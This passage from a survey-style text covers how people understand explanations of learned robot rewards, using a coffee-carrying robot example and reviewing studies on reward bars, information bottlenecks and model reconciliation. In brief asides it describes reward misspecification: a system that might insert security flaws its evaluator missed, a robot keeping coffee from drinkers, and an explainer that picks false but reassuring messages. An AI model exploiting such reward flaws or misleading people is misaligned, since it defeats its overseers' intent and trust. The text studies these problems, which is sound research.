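We shouldn't count on people to notice an omission by themselves. *How people detect incomplete explanations* proposes that people turn a causal explanation into a mental model of how the causes and effects fit together. An explanation seems complete if one model is enough, and incomplete if people have to consider several. *New theory on explanatory completeness* describes five studies by Joanna Korman and a colleague that support this theory. If the theory also applies to lists of penalties, the robot's list is likely to seem complete, because its three clear penalties are easy to combine into one model, and nothing in that model shows that the laptop was left out.

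A general warning that the explanation is simplified doesn't help much either, because it is true of almost every explanation and gives the listener nothing to act on. It is better to state a limit, such as "Nothing else changes a path's score by more than one point," which covers everything missing from the list in 11 words. The owner can infer from this that the robot has no serious penalty for flying over laptops, but only if they think of laptops. If the owner has a laptop, it would be kinder to tell them this directly.

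### An engineer, a user and an auditor

Three people hear the same explanation, that the robot loses one point per metre travelled, two per second spent close to a person and ten per spill. An office worker wants to know where it is safe to leave things. An engineer wants to know why the robot sometimes takes the longer of two paths. An auditor has to certify that the robot won't damage equipment.

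| Listener | Understands the components? | Which omission matters? | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | In their everyday sense | Laptops | "It does not avoid laptops." |
| Engineer | Yes, including how the robot measures them | Turns | The weight of −0.1 per turn |
| Auditor | Only with documentation of how the robot measures them | Possibly anything | A limit on the effect of everything left out, with evidence for it |

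The user is the most likely to be content with a simplified explanation, but is also the worst served by it. Robert Hoffman and colleagues, whose work Anderson and colleagues draw on, distinguish an explanation's "goodness", which an expert judges in advance, from "satisfaction", which is whether the recipient finds it adequate. A short list of familiar words can easily satisfy the user, and nothing in it would prompt further questions until something goes wrong, such as coffee spilling on the keyboard.

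The engineer needs more detail than the user but can absorb it easily. "Turns: −0.1" is a complete explanation to someone who knows that the number is a weight, that the robot counts at most ten turns, and that the penalty for each metre is ten times as large. The user would need a paragraph to understand the same thing. The engineer can also run the reward network on any path that looks odd, so an omission is inconvenient but needn't mislead them.

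The purpose of an audit is to find what others have overlooked, so nobody can say in advance which omissions are harmless. If an explainer leaves out turns to keep things simple for the user, the auditor may suspect the explainer of hiding something. The auditor also can't take the components on trust, and will ask how close counts as "close" and how the robot detects a spill, which the user never thought to ask because the words were so familiar.

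### One name for two things

Suppose the robot detects spills by weighing the cup, and counts one whenever the weight drops suddenly. This count includes every sip that someone takes while the robot is holding the cup. It misses slow leaks, because the weight never drops suddenly. If the owner would count s spills, l of them slow leaks, and people take k sips, then the robot counts

g = s − l + k

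A penalty of ten points for each spill on the robot's count is therefore

−10g = −10s + 10l − 10k

In the owner's terms, the robot loses ten points for each spill that isn't a slow leak and ten for each sip. A robot trained on this reward has an incentive to keep the coffee away from anyone who wants to drink it. Yet a list of the reward's weights would show "spills: −10", which the owner would find clear.

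This is the hardest case for the claim that short explanations work when people understand the components, because the owner appears to understand them. The explanation seems only two words long because it uses a name the owner already knows, but an accurate one would also have to define what the robot counts as a spill. An unfamiliar name would have been safer. If the list had said "sudden weight losses: −10", the owner might have asked what those were.

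When the two counts differ, the owner's prediction is wrong by the difference multiplied by the weight. One sip puts the prediction off by ten points, whereas a disagreement over whether a gentle curve counts as a turn puts it off by 0.1. An explainer who can't check every name should start with those where the weight and the likely disagreement are both large. Asking owners whether they understand the word won't help, so they need to see a case where the two meanings give different results, such as the score for a journey on which somebody took a sip.

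### When does feedback determine the reward?

The same mismatch can occur while people are teaching a system. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but they believed it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback. An algorithm that links this feedback to what the hand actually did will learn to reward placing the hand in front of the ball. Lang and Forré suggest linking the feedback to what the person believed the hand did.

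Their model describes a person's view of a behaviour x as a list of feature strengths. The actual strength of feature i is λi(x), and the strength that the person believes it has is εi(x). The person likes or dislikes each feature to a degree wi, but may not be able to state these weights. The score that the behaviour deserves and the rating that the person gives it are

deserved score of x = λ1(x) w1 + λ2(x) w2 + …

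rating of x = ε1(x) w1 + ε2(x) w2 + …

The algorithm takes the ratings and both lists of strengths as input and has to find the weights. It can then use the actual strengths to score behaviour the person never rated or didn't understand.

In Lang and Forré's first example, a child called Alice rates four stories. The features are the amounts of rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons in each story.

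| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear | Scary | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Story 4 contains everything in story 2 twice, plus one more unit of non-linear storytelling. Two copies of story 2 would be worth 2, so the extra unit must be worth 4 − 2 = 2. Moral lessons must then be worth −1 for story 2 to total 1. Rule-breaking is worth −2, based on story 1, and scariness is worth 1, based on story 3. These four ratings are enough to score any story whose features we can measure.

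If Alice never rates story 3, any weight on scariness fits the remaining ratings. Outside knowledge can sometimes determine the weight. For example, if we already know that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, the weight on scariness must be 1, and three stories are enough.

In general, the feedback determines the score of every possible behaviour if we can build the actual features of each one out of the features that the person believed were present in what they rated, by multiplying and adding the lists. If we know nothing in advance about the weights, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. When it fails, there are changes to the weights that leave every rating the same but alter the score of something the system could do. The lessons in rooms without laptops were a failure of this kind, since no combination of paths with zero seconds above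 a laptop adds up to a path with two. (Lang and Forré call a model of someone's beliefs "complete" when no such ambiguity remains, which has nothing to do with completeness in Kulesza's sense.)

A person's mistakes can have the same effect as missing data. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator rates four pieces of computer code and doesn't notice that one contains a security flaw. The ratings are the same as if none of the code had a flaw, so they fit any weight on flaws, including a positive one. A system trained on the resulting reward might add flaws on purpose.

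Adding one piece of code with a flaw that the evaluator notices is enough to fix this, even if they still miss the flaw in the other piece. But the algorithm must be given the information about which flaw they missed. Suppose the evaluator gives valid code 1 point and takes off 5 for a flaw. Two valid pieces of code with the same flaw then get ratings of −4 and 1, depending on whether the evaluator noticed it. An algorithm that assumes the evaluator sees everything will average the two cases and estimate the penalty at 2.5, half of what it should be. An algorithm with the right model of the evaluator's beliefs recovers the full 5.

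All this requires a list of a person's features and what they believe about each behaviour, which nobody has. Lang and Forré prove that a different set of features will do if a linear translation turns it into the person's own features, with both their true values and the values the person believes they have, and if the ratings still leave no ambiguity. They suggest using the internal numbers of a large neural network, because other researchers have found that weighted sums of these numbers represent many human concepts. To imitate a person's blind spots, one might prompt the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version. Lang and Forré describe this as the most speculative part of their proposal and leave the experiments to others. Their theory also assumes that what people value is a weighted sum of features, and its main results assume that people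 can give exact numerical ratings.

The robot can learn as long as the translation exists, but an explainer also has to put it into words. What the owner calls spills are sudden weight losses, minus sips, plus slow leaks. If the robot can measure each of these separately, an explainer can tell the owner how the robot's count differs. If the robot can't detect slow leaks, no translation exists. The explainer can still warn the owner that the robot's reward has no penalty for leaks, but feedback can't teach the robot to avoid them until it can measure them.

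## What have studies with people found?

People can be wrong about whether they understand an explanation, so experimenters can't rely on asking them, even though that is the easiest method. Someone who has heard a short, clear list of the cup robot's penalties may feel sure they understand the robot and still leave a laptop in its way. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain that researchers in this field often don't test explanations on people at all, and that those who do often rely on ratings of confidence or understanding, which measure only people's opinions. Gyevnar and Towers recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation.

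### Measuring understanding and effort

In a feature ranking test, people rank the features of a reward by importance. The experimenter splits the ranking into pairwise comparisons, such as "spills matter more than distance", does the same for the true weights, and calculates

FR = comparisons in both sets / comparisons in at least one set

The cup robot's features, ranked by the size of their weights, are spills, closeness to people, distance, turns and laptops, which makes ten pairs to compare. If the owner puts laptops second but otherwise gets the order right, seven of the owner's comparisons are correct and three are wrong. The owner's comparisons and the correct ones then include 7 + 3 + 3 = 13 different comparisons, and the two sets share seven, so the score is 7/13, or 0.54. A random ranking of five features scores 0.36 on average, and only an exactly backwards ranking scores 0.

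The best demonstration test asks people to draw the path that they think the reward scores highest. The experimenter then scores it with the true reward R:

BD = 1 − (R(best path) − R(drawn path)) / (R(best path) − R(worst path))

The best possible path gets a score of 1 and the worst gets 0. An owner who believes that the robot avoids laptops would draw path B, which has a learned reward of −6.5, while path A has a reward of −4.3. If A is the best path and the worst has a reward of −26.3, the owner's score is 1 − 2.2/22 = 0.9. If the worst path's reward is only −8.7, the same mistake gets a score of 0.5. We therefore can't compare these scores between tasks unless the tasks have similar ranges of reward.

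Sanneman and Shah's 2021 plan included a simpler test, in which people choose between two behaviours. Asking the owner to choose between A and B would reveal the mistake at once, but someone who guessed would be right half the time. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) uses a related test. Researchers train several agents in one environment, each on a different reward, then show people an explanation of one agent's decisions and ask which reward that agent was pursuing.

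Sanneman (*Transparent Value Alignment*, 2023) tested four measures of this kind in an experiment, using a statistical method that finds which scores rise and fall together. The measures fell into two groups. One group measures feature alignment, which is how well a person knows the features and weights, and the other measures policy alignment, which is how well they know what behaviour follows.

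All these tests can miss a gap in someone's knowledge. The owner's mistake about laptops appears in the ranking only if laptops are on the list, and in the drawn path only if the test office contains a laptop.

Explanations also take effort, which researchers often measure with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their own performance, and their effort and frustration. These ratings are opinions, but how hard a task feels is partly subjective. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) uses a 21-point scale for each rating and averages the six. In that study, people reported an average workload of 11.87 when they steered a robot directly and 9.66 when the robot handled the details of movement.

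### Reward bars in a strategy game

One way to explain an agent's choice is to split its expected return by type of reward. Suppose the cup robot is choosing between paths A and B. For A, it expects −4 from distance and −0.3 from turns. For B, it expects −6 and −0.5. A chart with a bar for each number would show the owner that A wins because it is shorter, and that laptops don't come into it. In general, the value Q of taking action a in state s is the sum of one value for each type of reward c:

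Q(s, a) = sum over c of Q_c(s, a)

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested these reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University. None was majoring in computer science or had taken a course on AI. They watched an agent play a strategy game in which it attacked one quarter of the map at each of 14 decision points. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends. Before each move, participants predicted what the agent would attack. Then they saw the move, along with reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither.

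At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of concepts. People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers combined the groups, the benefit of reward bars was significant (p = 0.012), but the benefit of saliency maps was not (p = 0.086).

The reward bars also exposed a fault in the agent's predictions. The agent predicted large penalties for hurting its friends even when it was attacking an enemy, although it seemed never to attack a friend if it had another choice. It had sometimes attacked friends at random during training, and its predictions still allowed for such accidents. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all of them had seen reward bars. A reader could easily have blamed the reward function instead, because reward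 bars reflect both what an agent expects to happen and how its reward function scores those events.

Explanations helped people much less in predicting the agent's actions. Accuracy varied widely between decision points, and no group improved as the session went on. At one decision point, 77% of participants guessed wrong, typically because they expected the agent to attack a tank that looked weak or threatening. Most of those who guessed right had seen reward bars. But at three other decision points, people with both kinds of explanation did worst and people with neither did best. Anderson and colleagues picked out these patterns after seeing the results, so the patterns are only suggestive.

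The evidence is clearer that the combination was hard work. At every decision point, having both explanations slowed people down by more than the sum of the delays from bars alone and maps alone. People with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. One of them called it "confusing all around".

### Better answers without more satisfaction

Reward bars worked better when the test was about an agent's priorities. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents with different priorities in a driving simulator and in Ms. Pac-Man. After screening, the driving study had 127 participants and the Pac-Man study had 159. Participants saw either important moments from the agent's behaviour or moments picked at random, and some in each group also saw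 reward bars. Participants then judged which of two types of reward had higher priority for the agent, or whether both had equal priority.

Reward bars improved the answers in both environments, but picking important moments helped overall only in Pac-Man. The table shows the success rates for one driving agent whose priorities were fairly close. It got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes.

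| Moments shown | Without bars | With bars |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 44% |
| Important | 26% | 55% |

The test suited the bars because they nearly show the answer. Septon and colleagues suggest this as one reason the choice of moments made little difference. The groups also saw different formats, with still images for people who had bars and short videos for those who didn't.

In the driving study, the groups with bars got more answers right, but confidence and satisfaction were about the same in all four groups. This supports Gyevnar and Towers's objection to relying on ratings.

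The Pac-Man agents also show why someone who knows every weight may still predict behaviour badly. An ordinary pill was worth 1 point, a power pill 5, and a ghost between 20 and 160. An agent trained on these values concentrated on ordinary pills because there were so many of them. Someone who saw only these values would probably expect it to chase ghosts. The bars avoid this problem because they show the total reward the agent expects from each source.

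### More features mean more work

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared many kinds of explanation for rewards with different numbers of features. As the number of features grew, people reported a higher workload and understood the reward less well. Giving people direct information about the reward worked well regardless of the reward's complexity. This is a better result than we might have expected, since Sanneman and Shah had earlier suggested that lists may work best for rewards with few features.

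However, direct information that gave all or nearly all of the reward was associated with a higher workload. Abstractions supported understanding better than any method except direct information. When the reward was complex, they were also associated with lower workload and better ratings. Sanneman's thesis reports a similar trade-off between understanding and workload across experiments that also varied how many tasks people did at once and how many agents were involved.

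An engineer with plenty of time should therefore probably get the weights, while someone supervising three robots may do better with a few groups of features. But the groups must be well chosen, and Sanneman found that the right abstraction depends on the subject, the situation and the person. As we saw earlier, combining laptops and people into "things coffee could harm" hides the cup robot's fault.

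### Choosing groups with the information bottleneck

In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024) used a computer to choose the groups with the information bottleneck, a 1999 method for compressing data while keeping the part that helps to predict something else. Here, the method compresses the features X by putting each value of X into a group Z, while keeping what helps to predict the reward Y. The explanation gives one reward for each group.

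The method measures information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The complexity of a grouping, I(X; Z), is the number of bits we learn about the features when we hear which group they belong to. If each case belongs to exactly one group, and p(z) is the share of cases in group z, then

I(X; Z) = −sum over z of p(z) log₂ p(z)

Two equal groups have a complexity of 1 bit, four have 2 bits and eight have 3 bits. A single group has a complexity of 0, because hearing its name rules nothing out.

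The informativeness of a grouping, I(Y; Z), is the number of bits we learn about the reward when we hear the group. The information bottleneck looks for the grouping that maximises

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

The number β sets the penalty for each bit of complexity, so raising it leads to fewer, broader groups.

Suppose a floor has four squares, and a robot is equally likely to be in any of them. The robot gets a reward of 1 in either top square, which is in a corridor, and −1 in either bottom square, which is next to desks.

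| Grouping | Complexity | Informativeness | Value when β = 0.5 | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four squares together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top and bottom | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Left and right | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Each square separately | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

"Top and bottom" is the best choice because it keeps everything we need to predict the reward and nothing else. "Left and right" is just as complex but doesn't help predict the reward, since each side contains one good square and one bad one. If β is greater than 1, the penalty for complexity outweighs the benefit of even the best grouping, so the method puts all the squares in one group.

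The last column gives the distortion, which is the average squared error when we predict each reward from its group:

D = average of (predicted reward − actual reward)²

Sanneman and colleagues judged their explanations by distortion instead of informativeness, because rewards can take any value on a scale. Informativeness depends only on how well a grouping separates different rewards, so confusing a reward of 1 with 0.9 can lose as many bits as confusing it with −1. Distortion is based on squared error, so the second mistake counts as 400 times as bad, and the best prediction for a group is its average reward.

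People may already group things in this way. "Crimson" picks out a colour more precisely than "red", but a language with more colour words is more complex. Sanneman and colleagues cite research that found many languages' vocabularies come close to the best possible balance between complexity and informativeness.

### Grids and colours

Sanneman and colleagues tested the predictions that people understand a reward function less well when its explanation has more distortion, and that more complex explanations take them more work.

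The first experiment used two grids of 25 squares. In the "Manhattan" grid, the reward was 1 at one square and fell by 0.33 with each step away from it, down to −1. In the other grid, each square had a random reward between −1 and 1. The explanations were coloured maps that divided a grid into one to eight regions and gave each region a single reward.

Good groupings have less distortion as they become more complex, so the researchers also needed bad ones to separate the effects of complexity and distortion. They made these by using the method to predict a square's column or row instead of its reward. This grouped the squares into strips, which could be as complex as the good groupings but generally had more distortion. Grouping by reward, column or row at five levels of complexity gave 15 explanations for each grid.

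Fifty-one people took part online, and the researchers left out six who failed attention checks or gave incomplete answers. Each person saw one explanation of each grid, ranked parts of the grid by reward, chose the best path from a start to a goal, and answered the NASA-TLX workload questions.

The second experiment used 122 colours instead of squares. One reward function was the amount of blue in a colour. The other divided the range of blue into eight bands and gave them rewards in a scrambled order, so two nearly identical shades could have rewards of 0.5 and −0.5. For the bad groupings, the method predicted the wrong reward function or the amount of red. Participants ranked colours and then chose a path through a grid of coloured samples. Forty-seven people took part, and the researchers excluded two.

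The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 if two quantities always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises.

| Reward | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best demonstration | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Manhattan grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |
| Colours, amount of blue | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (p = 0.06) |
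| Colours, scrambled | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

All correlations listed without a p-value were significant at p < 0.001. Distortion predicted feature rankings for every reward, but complexity predicted workload in only one of the four cases when they were analysed separately. When the researchers combined the two rewards in each experiment and allowed for differences between people, complexity significantly affected workload in both experiments. Distortion still had no significant effect on the paths people chose in the colour experiment (p = 0.12).

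For the grids, the combined analysis gave these lines of best fit:

best demonstration = 1.02 − 2.19 × distortion

workload = 79.8 + 33.5 × complexity

According to the first line, people whose explanation has no distortion choose almost perfect paths, and each extra 0.1 of distortion lowers their score by about 0.22. According to the second line, moving from two equal regions to eight adds 2 bits of complexity and about 67 points of workload. The colour task was harder even at zero complexity, where the predicted workload was 156.

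Much of the link between distortion and feature ranking probably follows from the design, although it looks like the strongest result. If a map gives two squares the same reward, nobody can tell from the map which square is better. The correlation of −0.97 may therefore show little more than that people can read a coloured map. The scores are also hard to interpret, because even with no distortion, the line of best fit gives a feature ranking score of 0.35, about what random rankings would get under the published formula. The paths are better evidence of understanding, because people had to use what they had learned to make a plan.

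Sanneman and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak results with colours. Some people chose the best path by luck, even when their explanation contained no useful information. The explanation was also separate from the grid where people planned their path, so they had to match each sample to a colour on a chart before using it. In the first experiment, by contrast, the map covered the same squares as the task. A good grouping can therefore do little to help people if it is presented in a form that is hard to use.

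Distortion is also an average, so it can hide rare dangers, as a surrogate's average error can. If a spill loses 10 points and happens in one step out of 10,000, leaving spills out of an explanation adds only 0.01 to its distortion.

### Teaching people by showing behaviour

A robot can show people what it does and let them work out its reward, instead of describing the reward. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, used tests to estimate what each learner believed, then chose further demonstrations based on that estimate. This reduced the regret of people's test answers, meaning how far the answers' reward fell short of the best possible, by 43% compared with a baseline.

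In the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (online August 2026), Narayan (2025) tested whether people learn more by correcting mistakes, which often helps students remember mathematics. Thirty-nine people learned about two robots. One delivered a package across a small grid and lost points for each step and for crossing mud. The other lost fewer points per step if it picked up a skateboard.

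Everyone watched the same demonstrations and took practice tests, with feedback on wrong answers. The control group predicted the robot's path in each test. Another group also explained their reasoning. The rest saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it and corrected it. Narayan chose these paths from common mistakes in earlier data. For example, many people had underestimated the penalty for mud and taken a short cut through it.

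The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in how many paths they got right, how much reward their paths lost, how much they felt they had learned, or how taxing they found the task. Thirty people returned about a day later for another test, but five of the 13 who had only explained their reasoning did not. The control group did worse than before and the other two groups did better, though these differences were not significant either (p = 0.23 for the change in regret). Narayan takes this pattern as a sign that explaining and correcting help people remember, and estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people in each group, and perhaps 40.

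People's written explanations are more informative. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 reasoned mostly about rewards and costs. One described "testing my theory of green's value". These 15 generally did better than people who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the task, though they may already have been better at such puzzles.

If most people who watch a robot try to work out its weights, giving them the weights could save them that work. That would fit Sanneman and Shah's finding that direct information works well. Narayan's experiment can't test this, because everyone in it learned from demonstrations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* does compare showing behaviour with naming features, but as ways to show people what they should teach a robot next.

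### From small rewards to large ones

The researchers in these studies could mark people's answers because they had chosen the rewards themselves. With a reward learned by a neural network, there may be no true weights to compare a person's ranking with, and finding the best and worst paths may take too much computation. Asking people to choose between two behaviours is the easiest test to use on a large reward, because we only need the network's score for each behaviour.

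Saying which of 25 squares a robot is in takes less than 5 bits, but describing a situation with 95 yes-or-no features could take up to 95 bits. At that complexity, the line for workload would predict a score above 3,000, while the graphs of the grid results only go up to about 300, so the line can't continue that far. Sanneman and colleagues warn that it may also fail for very simple explanations, if people find them hard to interpret.

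They expect approximate methods to make the information bottleneck practical for larger problems. But using these methods would mean estimating the distortion from a sample of cases, which could miss rare faults just as a surrogate's can.

Failures in small tasks are more likely than successes to carry over to larger ones. If two kinds of explanation overload people in a game with 14 decisions, more detail is unlikely to be easier to absorb when the reward function is larger. But people who can plan a path from a map of 25 squares may still not understand a reward function with a hundred features, which nobody could draw on one map.

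The participants also had little reason to expect anything in particular of these rewards. Narayan replaced the mud with plain yellow squares so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. But the owner of a cup robot has strong views about coffee and laptops, which could make an explanation easier to follow or lead them to assume a penalty that isn't there. The tests measured whether people had learned a reward, not whether they could tell it was the wrong one.

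## How does knowing the intended reward change what a good explanation is?

"The robot prefers short paths and avoids people and spills" is an accurate summary of the cup robot's learned reward, and an equally accurate one of the reward its owner intended. An owner who hears it can't tell which reward the robot has, and will probably assume the robot has the intended one.

It would be more useful to tell the owner how the two rewards differ. Subtracting the intended reward from the learned reward gives

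(−d − 2p − 10s − 0.1t) − (−d − 4c − 2p − 10s) = 4c − 0.1t

In the difference between the learned and intended rewards, everything the robot learned correctly cancels out. This leaves two terms: the missing penalty of four points for each second above a laptop, and a stray penalty on turns, which is usually too small to matter. In words, "the robot gets no penalty for time above the laptop". This is an explanation by difference, which includes only the ways the learned reward differs from what the listener intends or expects.

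The difference also shows why the robot takes the wrong path. Path A spends two seconds above a laptop and has three turns, so the learned reward overrates it by 8 − 0.3 = 7.7 points. It underrates path B by 0.5 points. These errors add up to 8.2 points, which turns the owner's 6-point preference for B into the robot's 2.2-point preference for A.

Before subtracting, we have to put both rewards on the same scale. If the algorithm had learned double the weights, the robot would behave the same, but the subtraction would give −d + 4c − 2p − 10s − 0.2t, which looks like five faults. Halving the learned weights leaves only the two real faults. If nobody knows the right scale, we can try several and keep the one that leaves the fewest terms. Potential shaping can also create false differences, so we should remove it before subtracting.

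The difference between the learned and intended rewards is short when the learned reward is mostly right. If a robot has learned 93 of 95 weights correctly, its owner needs to hear about only two. But a visitor who doesn't know what the owner intended would learn nothing about how the robot treats people from the difference "4c − 0.1t", and the ordinary summary would be more useful to them.

### What a list of features cannot show

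Suppose two offices have robots with the same learned reward. One owner worries about laptops, while the other has no laptops but keeps rare orchids. Any method that looks only at the learned reward will give both owners the same explanation, although one needs to hear about laptops and the other about orchids. A better method for interpreting neural networks wouldn't help, because the network contains no information about what either owner wanted.

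Listing the features with zero weight doesn't solve the problem either, because the list could go on indefinitely. An explainer needs some information about the intended reward to pick out the feature that matters.

Some of this information may be in the lessons. *Robots That Know What to Ask* starts from the observation that people control the features they attend to, so those features vary little between demonstrations, while neglected features vary widely. The method assumes that the probability of a demonstration is proportional to

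exp(β1 w1 f1 + β2 w2 f2 + …)

where wi is the person's weight on feature i and βi is how carefully they attended to it. Only the product of the two appears in the formula. If it is zero, the demonstrations can't show whether the person doesn't care about laptops or was just busy keeping the cup upright, so the robot has to ask.

But it shouldn't ask about everything that varies. In one set of tests, four of the eight features were distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, which the simulated person didn't care about. The system asked a language model which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task, and dropped the rest. In effect, the language model roughly guessed the intended reward, and a guess based on typical people could easily miss the orchids.

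The cup robot's original lessons would need a different check. They included no laptops, so the time above a laptop never varied, and a test for wide variation could wrongly count this as perfect avoidance of laptops.

If the feature isn't on the robot's list, neither the data nor the language model can identify it. A person then has to teach the robot the feature, for example with the feature traces described earlier, which Bobu and Tomlin introduced in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020). The feature may also be more complicated than its name suggests. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) includes a case in which a robot should avoid a laptop only when carrying an open cup. If the cup robot's owner wanted the same thing, the robot's learned reward would be nearly right for closed cups, and "time above the laptop costs nothing" would describe a fault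 only for open ones.

### What the owner wants and what the owner expects

A person can want one thing from a robot and expect another. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) argue that an AI system needs a model of the person's goals and a model of what the person thinks the system's goals are. An explanation then has two differences to cover. Subtracting the intended reward from the learned reward shows what is wrong with the robot, and subtracting the expected reward instead shows what will surprise the person.

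Here are three owners with the same intended reward but different expectations. The letter h stands for seconds spent close to a houseplant.

| What the owner expects | What would surprise the owner | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The robot learned what I meant | 4c − 0.1t | 4c − 0.1t |
| The robot never saw a laptop, so it ignores them | −0.1t | 4c − 0.1t |
| The robot learned what I meant, but also loses 3 points for each second close to a plant | 4c − 0.1t + 3h | 4c − 0.1t |

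An explainer who responds only to surprise would leave out some real faults and explain behavior that is fine. An owner who already expects the robot to ignore laptops doesn't need an explanation, but the robot still needs fixing. If another owner expects it to avoid plants, they will be surprised when it brushes past one, although nothing is wrong.

### Explanation as model reconciliation

The best-known theory of explanation by difference concerns how a robot's plan differs from what a person expects. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) criticize earlier systems for justifying their plans only in terms of their own models, which they call a "soliloquy". In their theory, a robot's plan needs explaining when it is the best plan in the robot's model of the task but not in the person's model of the robot. An explanation is a set of corrections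 to the person's model that together make the robot's plan the best one in that model. Each correction makes the person's model agree with the robot's on one more point, and a search algorithm looks for the smallest such set.

Their example is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may fall over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A person who knows none of this expects Fetch to pick up a block, drive elsewhere and put it down, and can't see why it stops to tuck its arm. The smallest explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm.

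Such a short explanation can fail once the person learns more. If they later discover that driving also requires a lowered torso, but still don't know that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan will seem to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no remaining difference between the models can invalidate it. Adding that tucking the arm lowers the torso would make this explanation monotonic.

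The same method works for the cup robot. Suppose the owner expects it to have learned the intended reward, and sees it take path A. Correcting the owner's weight on turns doesn't explain the choice, because A would score −12.3 and B −6.5. Correcting the weight on laptops raises A to −4, above B's −6. The smallest explanation is therefore that the learned reward has no penalty for time above the laptop.

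There can be more than one smallest explanation. Suppose the robot had also learned a penalty of five points per metre instead of one. Correcting only the distance weight gives A a score of −28 and B a score of −30, so "it dislikes long paths five times as much as you think" also explains the choice. Both explanations are true and equally short, but an owner who hears only about distance will still believe that the robot tries to avoid laptops. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people value such formally equivalent explanations differently. Chakraborti and colleagues treat all corrections as equally important, but their search can also give each one its own cost, which would let a designer favour corrections about faults.

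A more basic limit of the method for finding faults is that it starts only when a plan looks wrong. If the shortest path through a room happens to avoid the laptop, the owner and the robot will agree on it, and the owner won't learn that the penalty is missing. An owner who wants to know about every fault needs the whole difference between the rewards, not just the part that explains one path.

After a successful explanation, the owner expects the robot to carry coffee over laptops but still doesn't want it to, so the question of what to do next remains open. Chakraborti and colleagues let the person either accept the correction or negotiate, for example by asking for a change to the robot's model.

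### Estimating what the listener expects

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot knows the person's model and that the person can find the best plan as well as the robot can. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, where the two models may have different rewards, and doesn't require the robot to know the person's model. The system learns from earlier users which robot actions people find puzzling after receiving different messages. It then picks a set of messages that takes little effort to communicate and should leave few actions puzzling.

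In one test, 45 online workers watched a warehouse robot take a fragile box on a detour to an inspection station. The researchers excluded seven who found nothing puzzling before seeing any messages. A decision tree trained on the other 38 workers' answers predicted held-out answers about 94% of the time. It also predicted that people would understand the detour if told only that fragile boxes need inspection, presumably because they could infer that this box was fragile.

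Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the method does not require the messages to be true. An owner who is falsely told that the laptop is waterproof may stop worrying about path A, so the algorithm could count this message as a good explanation.

Kraske, Saksena and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search*, estimate a user's weights from a single disagreement. The user rejects the algorithm's choice and suggests another. The method then looks for the weights v closest to the algorithm's own weights w that would make the user's choice at least as good:

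minimise |v1 − w1| + |v2 − w2| + …

In their example, an algorithm sends two repair workers to the same building, where an unrepaired fault costs twice as much as in either of two other buildings. A user would rather send one of the workers elsewhere. The method estimates that the user gives faults in that building only 68% of the weight the algorithm gives them, so the system can remind the user that those faults cost more.

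The cup robot shows how uncertain such an estimate can be. Suppose the owner rejects path A and suggests B, which has a learned score 2.2 points lower. A penalty of 1.1 points per second above a laptop would close the gap. So would removing the penalties on distance and turns, which changes the weights by the same total, 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. One choice therefore doesn't show whether the owner cares about laptops or just doesn't mind long paths. If laptops aren't on the feature list, the method can't produce the right answer, and the system may report to the owner that they don't seem to mind long paths.

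When the method does pick the laptop, it underestimates the owner's true penalty of 4 because it stops as soon as the two paths are tied. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that many different weights can fit one choice and that their estimate may be poor when the user's weights are far from the algorithm's. They suggest several rounds of explanation and feedback. Their paper is a proof of concept and includes no study with users.

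### When do people ask for an explanation?

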